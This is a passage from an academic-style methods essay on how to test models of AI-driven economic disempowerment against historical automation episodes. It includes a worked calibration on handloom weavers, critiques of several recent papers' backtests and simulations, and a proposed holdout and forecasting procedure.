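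AI is also spreading faster than earlier machines. Power looms took about twenty years to go from weaving 1 percent of British cotton cloth to weaving 55 percent. Mechanical telephone switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

Borri and colleagues measured AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They classed a response as agent use if it ended with a call to a software tool. Agent use rose from 1.8 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 371 trillion in September 2026, and its share of all use on the service rose from 8.5 to 77 percent.

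Use grew two-hundredfold, but displaced work need not have grown in proportion. To look for an effect on hiring, Borri and colleagues estimated each company's exposure from how its share price moved with weekly growth in agent use, after adjusting for overall market movements. They then compared job advertisements at 1,784 listed companies. Over the six months after the Claude Code release, growth in advertisements was 4.7 percent lower at companies with one standard deviation more exposure. Before the release, exposure and growth in advertisements were not significantly related.

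The effect was also broader than that of switchboards or looms. Estimates over the whole period were negative in all five industry groups, most negative in health, and similar across the country's four main regions. Still, share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and because the comparison is between companies, it can't show whether total hiring fell.

Some historical rates remain useful even if AI spreads faster than earlier machines did. A modeler can estimate the speed of adoption from current AI data and keep the historical rates for how people respond, because people still take years to retrain and decades to retire, and they vote only every few years. After Parliament refused weavers a minimum wage, 26 years passed before it set up a select committee, and American tariffs came about a decade after the main surge in Chinese imports. If political responses remain that slow, AI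 could do much of its damage before governments respond.

### Soldiers, officials and resistance

All the governments in these episodes depended on people to keep order, as at Peterloo and in the Swing riots. AI might replace soldiers and officials as well as workers, and a government that no longer needed their cooperation would have less to fear from unrest. None of the seven cases tests this, so a modeler should give the strength of this effect a very wide range and report how much the results depend on it.

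*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. It argues that Kulveit and co-authors include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. It also says they discuss conflict only briefly because they assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. As evidence that people resist disruptive technology, it cites the Swing riots and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12.

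The historical cases support only part of this objection. Displaced people often resisted, but few recovered what they had lost, and the paper acknowledges that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. It also suggests that the workers AI displaces may organize better because many are highly skilled, but the table gives little reason to expect that skill will be enough. Longshoremen won because they could close a port and control who worked there, and few office workers have similar leverage.

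The paper's more useful idea for modelers is that expectations alone can change events. It uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. American dockworkers are a small example of people acting in advance, as their current contract bans fully automated terminals until 2030. A model in which people respond only to income they have already lost cannot produce such a contract.

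### Firm targets, loose bounds and illustrations

The firm targets meet the conditions for a good target well enough to justify rejecting a model that misses them. Loose bounds have a reliable direction but an uncertain size, so they should rule out only extreme settings. Illustrations can suggest what to put into a model, but a modeler shouldn't reject a setting for failing to match one.

| Status | Pattern | Suggested tolerance |
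|---|---|---|
| Firm | Weavers' pay halves long before their numbers do | A lag of 15 to 25 years |
| Firm | The decline of farm horses speeds up | 5% error on each count |
| Firm | Operators' jobs vanish at once, incumbents lose and entrants move to other work | The study's standard errors |
| Firm | New York dockworkers' numbers fall 55% while relative pay rises from 1.0 to 1.75 | 0.2 on relative pay |
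| Firm | British dockworkers' numbers halve in about six years, then fall by three-quarters within three years of abolition | 5% error on the counts |
| Firm | Support for farm owners does not fall in proportion to their economic share | A coupling of −0.5 to 0 |
| Loose | Riots by people without the vote shift seats toward reform but win them no vote | 4 to 14 points |
| Loose | Public payments replace a small part of earnings lost to imports | 5 to 35% |
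| Loose | Tariffs move votes but hardly change employment | 0.1 to 1.5 points of vote share |
| Loose | Sharecroppers' farms disappear faster than other farms | Direction only |
| Illustration | Hand spinners lose their work by 1834 | None |
| Illustration | Indian weaving towns with better opportunities protest more | None |

Of the six firm tests, only the farm subsidies test how voice responds to a group's economic decline. A model could pass the other five with almost any value for that coupling.

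## A worked test of a small model, and the tests made so far

A modeler can work through a historical test by hand using the case of the handloom weavers. The model below has one equation and one unknown parameter, far fewer than a disempowerment model would need, but testing it raises most of the same problems.

### Weavers who follow the pay

Suppose people join or leave handloom weaving depending on how its weekly pay, *w*, compares with the factory wage, *v*. If *N* is the number of weavers, a simple version is

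$$\frac{d(\ln N)}{dt} = \kappa \,\ln\frac{w}{v}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of the trade. The trade grows when weavers earn more than factory hands, because the logarithm is then positive, and shrinks when they earn less. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how fast people respond.

The years 1806 to 1820 supply a value for κ. In Wood's figures, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, the number of weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, or 1.9 percent a year. Weavers earned 240d a week against a factory wage of 121d in 1806, a log gap of 0.68. By 1820 they earned 99d against 124d, a log gap of −0.23. If the gap closed at a steady rate, it averaged 0.23, so

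$$\kappa = \frac{0.0190}{0.230} \approx 0.0826.$$

In other words, a trade that pays 10 percent more than the factories grows by about 0.8 percent a year.

The model can now predict 1830, which played no part in the fit. Weavers' pay had fallen to 75d by then. If the factory wage was still 124d, the log gap was −0.50 in 1830 and averaged −0.364 over the decade. The prediction is

$$240{,}000 \times e^{\,10 \times 0.0826 \times (-0.364)} \approx 178{,}000 \text{ weavers.}$$

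Wood gives 240,000 for both 1825 and 1831, so the model is about 62,000 too low. In the model, weavers leave during a decade with hardly any recorded net departure.

### Whether a miss of 62,000 is too large

The implausibility is the miss divided by its typical error, with 3 as the usual cutoff. Parliamentary evidence put the number of weavers in the early 1830s between 200,000 and 250,000. If every figure in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 50,000/√12, or about 14,000. A modeler who also allows a model error of 21,000, for slumps and other things the equation leaves out, gets a combined error of about 25,000. The two choices give

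$$\frac{62{,}000}{14{,}000} \approx 4.4 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{62{,}000}{25{,}000} \approx 2.5.$$

The first rejects the model and the second keeps it, although the equation, data and prediction are the same. The result changes once the model error exceeds about 15,000, or 6 percent of the trade.

The result also depends on the wage path. A steady percentage decline would put weavers' pay at about 136d in 1815, but they probably earned roughly 165d. Adding the 165d figure to the path lowers κ to 0.058 and raises the prediction for 1830 to 194,000. With the smaller error, the implausibility is then 3.3, so the model still fails, but narrowly.

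### Two repairs that fit equally well

One way to repair the model is to let people leave more slowly than they join. An experienced weaver might keep weaving through bad years that would deter a newcomer. If people leave at a quarter of the speed at which they join, refitting the model to 1806–1820 gives speeds of 0.076 for joining and 0.019 for leaving.

Another is to lower the outside option. Mills preferred women and children, so a man who left the loom could not count on a factory wage. Suppose his prospects were worth 20 percent less than that wage, or about 99d a week in 1820. Weavers happened to earn the same amount that year, so they had no reason yet to leave. Refitting gives a κ of 0.042 in both directions.

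The table adds predictions for 1839, assuming that weavers' pay and the factory wage stayed at 75d and 124d after 1830.

| Version | Weavers in 1830 | Weavers in 1839 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 178,000 | 122,000 |
| Slower exit | 224,000 | 206,000 |
| Lower outside option | 226,000 | 204,000 |
| Wood's count | 240,000 | 135,000 |

Both repaired versions of the model pass the test for 1830, even with the smaller error. Their predictions differ by 2,000 people, about a seventh of that error, so the headcount isn't precise enough to distinguish them. A record of who joined and who left the trade could, but Wood counted only the total. If people stayed mainly because leaving was slow, the trade should have aged, as the stock of farm horses did once breeders cut back. If they stayed mainly because their prospects elsewhere were poor, young people should have kept joining.

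Both repaired models miss the 1839 count, with implausibilities of about 5 given an error of 14,000. The original model, which failed in 1830, comes within 13,000 of the count. A modeler who checked only the final figure would have kept the original and rejected the repairs. But the original is close only by accident, because its weavers leave steadily from about 1817, whereas in the record they stay until 1831 and then leave quickly.

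None of the three versions represents power looms directly. The looms affect the number of weavers only through pay, which hardly changed in the years when numbers began to collapse. A better model would probably need to include the amount of cloth that manufacturers still wanted woven by hand. It might also need an outside option that improved as factories hired more people in the 1830s. Each addition brings at least one more parameter, and this series has few independent figures left to fit it with.

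### A voice term the weavers cannot measure

A disempowerment model also needs a link from voice to income. Let *V* be the weavers' political voice on a scale from 0 to 1, let *b* be the strength of its effect on pay, and let *m* be the downward pressure on pay from everything else. Then

$$\frac{d(\ln w)}{dt} = -m + bV.$$

Between 1806 and 1830 pay fell by an average of 4.8 percent a year, so *m* − *bV* must equal 0.048 to match the data. If the weavers had no voice, *V* is 0 and *b* drops out of the equation, so setting *b* to 0 or to 1,000 gives the same pay, number of weavers and implausibility.

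Assuming that the weavers had a little political voice hardly helps to estimate *b*. Suppose *V* was 0.01, since Parliament did receive their petitions. A model with *b* = 0 and *m* = 0.048 then fits exactly as well as one with *b* = 1 and *m* = 0.058. Even if *m* were known to be 0.048, *b* would have to reach about 0.96 before voice raised the 1830 pay index by 8 points, its observation error. With *b* that large, the pay of a group with full political voice would multiply by 2.6 every year. The weavers' data therefore rule out only implausibly large values of *b*.

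Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, had the same difficulty with a model of people losing skills as they delegate work to machines. In their equation, skill grows with practice at a rate α and decays with delegation at a rate β. They first fitted it to the average mathematics score of wealthy countries in the PISA school tests from 2003 to 2022. The equation fitted well, but it did so about equally well with any α between 0.0001 and 0.1. They then fitted 15 countries together, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. Because adoption ranged from 2 percent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 percent in Sweden, they could narrow α to between 0.008 and 0.038.

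A modeler could use the same approach for voice by fitting the model jointly to the weavers and to groups that had more voice, such as farm owners and dockworkers. This works only if the groups don't differ in other ways that affect pay, and these groups plainly do. Park and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, since scores in countries that adopted the internet quickly may have fallen for other reasons. They acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

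Their model comparison also looks weaker than they suggest. They count three parameters for their own model and 16 and 30 for two rivals, and report that theirs has the best BIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters (521, against 547 and 541; lower is better). But their equation also needs a starting score for each of the 15 countries. If it takes those scores from the data, they are in effect 15 more parameters, which would add 15 × ln(102), or about 69, to the model's BIC and put it last.

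Park and colleagues' most alarming result is a threshold of AI capability beyond which human skill collapses. They write that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which comes from the form of the equations. Likewise, for any disempowerment model with a tipping point, a good fit to the period before that point doesn't show that the tipping point exists.

### Bayraktar's backtest on four past episodes

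Researchers have tested few models of automation against historical cases. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) is an exception. Its main model follows households with different skills and wealth, and compares the economies they settle into at different levels of automation. Bayraktar derives a simpler statistic from this model, with three parts: extra spending by the owners of machines, general changes in labor income, and income lost by the most exposed workers. A positive total means the gains from automation outweigh the losses, a negative total means the reverse, and a total near zero means they roughly balance.

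Bayraktar applies the statistic to four past episodes and to AI today, and reports four matches with the expected sign, one match for a mixed case and no misses. The table shows where each value came from.

| Episode | Value | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution | 0.0000 | Coded as near the boundary because wages lagged behind productivity |
| Electrification | +0.0764 | Coded as a case of broad gains |
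| Computerization | 0.0000 | Coded as mixed because some workers gained and others lost |
| Industrial robots | −0.0075 | Measured effects on wages and employment |
| AI today | −0.0036 | The paper's own baseline assumptions |

For the three oldest episodes, Bayraktar chose values "disciplined by the sign evidence". The inputs were therefore chosen to fit the answer expected from the historical literature, and the test then confirmed that they agreed with it. The figure for electrification is the same as in a hypothetical scenario elsewhere in the paper that assumes a broad productivity dividend. Of that figure, 0.0164 comes from the distribution of American share ownership in 2025. The remainder is exactly 0.06, which looks like a chosen number rather than a measurement from the 1920s.

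The robot row does use real estimates, from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American local labor markets. Bayraktar adds a wage loss of 0.42 percent to an employment loss of 0.33 percent, but leaves out spending by the owners of machines because that study did not measure it. The total could therefore only be negative. Adding the spending figure used for AI today, 0.0164, would have made the total +0.0089, which has the wrong sign. That addition would make little sense, since one figure is per dollar of profit and the other per robot, but this difference in units also means the rows do not all measure the same thing.

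AI today is not a past episode, and its target and value come from the same calibration, so they must match. None of the five rows could have been a miss. Bayraktar acknowledges this for the older cases, calling them a sign check and the weakest part of the exercise, but a reader who sees only the tally would think the model had passed a much stronger test.

A test that could fail might begin with the cotton figures. By 1820, weavers' losses exceeded factory workers' gains by about £65,000 a week, so the statistic for that industry would be negative unless mill owners' extra spending exceeded that gap. A historian could try to estimate that spending without knowing which result would support the model. Losses in one industry don't establish the sign for the whole country, but they make a value of exactly zero seem chosen for convenience.

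Passing a sign test would be little evidence that a model gets the timing right. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), which scores occupations by how much of their work AI agents could take over, describes decades of automation forecasts as "directionally right but temporally wrong". A disempowerment model with that record would be of little use, because its warnings matter only if they come in time to act on.

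### Simulations fitted to their own output, or to nothing

*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject. It simulates workers moving among 464 American occupations over about 78 years, with a wave of automation after year 30. Its three unknown parameters are the rate at which employers dismiss workers, the rate at which they open vacancies, and the chance that a worker stays in the same occupation. The starting workforce and the usual moves between occupations come from surveys.

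Nobody has a record of such an automation wave, so Lopes Alves and colleagues fitted the model to simulated data, which they generated by running it with known parameter values. Their fitting method largely recovered those values.

This is a sensible test of a fitting method, and modelers should run it more often. It would have exposed the problem with the weavers' voice term immediately, since no method could recover *b* from artificial data in which *V* was zero. But it can't show that the model resembles a labor market, because a model with absurd assumptions about where displaced workers go could also pass.

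Simulations that deal directly with economic power have less behind them. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, computes the share of income that goes to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially any human work) and the capital it controls. The simulations use assigned parameter values. In the simplest version, the power of AI is its share of four exponents that describe how much each input contributes to output. The exponents for human labor and capital stay at 0.55 and 0.40, while those for AI labor and capital rise from 0.30 and 0.35 to 0.85 and 0.75. The share of power therefore rises from

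$$\frac{0.30+0.35}{1.60} \approx 41\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.85+0.75}{2.55} \approx 63\%$$

before the paper rescales it. The simulated loss of human power restates the assumption that AI's exponents will grow.

An earlier paper, *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025), assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does a larger share of the work, at a rate λ that it does not estimate. We can check this roughly against the weavers by using the share of cotton cloth woven by power looms in place of AI's share of work. From 1806 to 1820, that share rose from 0 to 10 percent while pay fell from 240d to 99d, which requires a λ of 8.9. From 1820 to about 1830, the share rose from 10 to 55 percent while pay fell from 99d to 75d, which requires a λ of 0.6. Complete automation would leave workers with about a hundredth of 1 percent of their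 old wage under the first value and 54 percent under the second.

Much of the early fall had other causes, so the second value is better, but the choice of λ still determines whether the model shows hardship or ruin. The paper's argument that wages go to zero also contains a mistake. In its first model, the wage is proportional to the number of workers raised to a negative power, so the wage rises as the number of workers falls. If labor's exponent in production is 0.6, cutting the workforce by 99 percent multiplies the wage by more than six, other things being equal.

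*The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which proposes a welfare measure for governing AI, holds its parameters for inequality and automation fixed. The paper acknowledges that in practice they change together, because automation shifts labor's share of income, and rising inequality can cause political instability that limits further automation. This feedback is the most important thing for a disempowerment model to measure. According to the paper, measuring it would require either estimates from data over time or an explicit model of bargaining between workers and owners.

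### A test that two opposite theories pass

A test against real data can still be weak. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an economy in which AI quickly reduces work at existing firms and slowly creates work at new ones. A sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, which is closer to how firms have adopted AI, paid hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent, and the loss disappears after about seven years.

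Esposito and Zhang then looked at American jobs gained and lost up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their model predicts this result but, as they point out, so does the theory that AI has had no effect on payrolls. The test can provide evidence against a model that predicts large, immediate losses, but it can't support their model over the no-effect theory.

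Their evidence from the computing era is clearer on the early job losses than on the later recovery. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation had lost an extra 5.0 percent of their 1978 employment at older firms, with a standard error of 1.8. By 1998, newer firms in those industries had added an extra 5.9 percent, but with a standard error of 7.2, so the recovery could have been large or absent.

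### Holding a case back

Applying the weavers' equation to New York's longshoremen between 1963 and 1979 is a harder test than predicting the weavers' next decade. κ stays at 0.0826, and manufacturing pay serves as the outside option. The longshoremen's relative pay rose from 1.0 to 1.75, an average log gap of about 0.28, so the equation predicts that their workforce would grow from 24,605 to about 35,600. It fell to 11,065. Even with an error of 5,000, nearly half the observed count, the implausibility is 4.9.

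The equation also fails for the telephone operators, because their pay gave them no reason to leave. It might describe a trade that anyone can enter and nobody can be dismissed from, but testing it on other occupations shows that it is not a general law of displacement, and fitting it more closely to the weavers would not have shown this.

A modeler could respond by adding a switch for controlled entry, but its setting has to come from facts known at the start, such as a union contract or a licensing board. If the modeler chooses the setting after seeing the headcount, the model has been fitted to the held-out case.

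For a full disempowerment model, a fair procedure would run as follows:

1. Choose the cases, targets and tolerances, and publish the reasons for them, before running the model.
2. Generate artificial data with known parameters and check that the fitting method recovers them. Report any parameter it can't recover as unmeasured.
3. Work out what a model with no effect of machines would predict for each target. Where the two predictions differ by less than the error, the target can't support either.
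4. Fit the model to every case but one and freeze the parameters. For the remaining case, supply only the starting conditions and the spread of the machine, then predict income, numbers and voice.
5. Repeat with each case held back in turn, and publish every miss along with its size.

Giving the model the spread of the machine as an input makes the test easier, because the model then has to predict only how people respond. A model meant to explain adoption as well should also predict the spread.

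The procedure is weakest for the most important part of the model, the coupling from economic share to voice. Only the farm owners provide a series for this coupling, so a modeler can use them to fit it or to test it, but not both. British dockworkers can serve as a crude second case. The coupling fitted to the farm owners implies that a group's protection does not weaken as the group shrinks. This was true on the docks only until 1989, and a modeler should report the result as a failed prediction.

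These tests are also weak because modelers already know what happened to the weavers and the horses. Freezing the parameters doesn't stop that knowledge from influencing their choice of equations. A less familiar episode would make a better test, especially if a historian released its wage records only after the modeler had published a prediction.

Only forecasts of the future can test a model on outcomes that nobody has seen. Lee proposes shared competitions in which labor specialists choose the outcomes, such as employment or wages by occupation, and teams forecast them from common data. Organizers would score the forecasts repeatedly as results arrive, using rules that penalize misplaced confidence. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. If an event never occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 90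 percent chance scores 0.81, while one who gave it 60 percent scores 0.36. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* already provides some material for such a competition, with projections for 236 occupations in five American technology regions between 2025 and 2030.

Scoring models early can be misleading. Lee warns that some outcomes take years to appear and that agencies keep revising their employment statistics. Esposito and Zhang add that payroll data record losses at existing firms promptly and jobs at new firms late, so early figures overstate displacement. A competition that declared its winners after two years would tend to favor the models that predict the most displacement.
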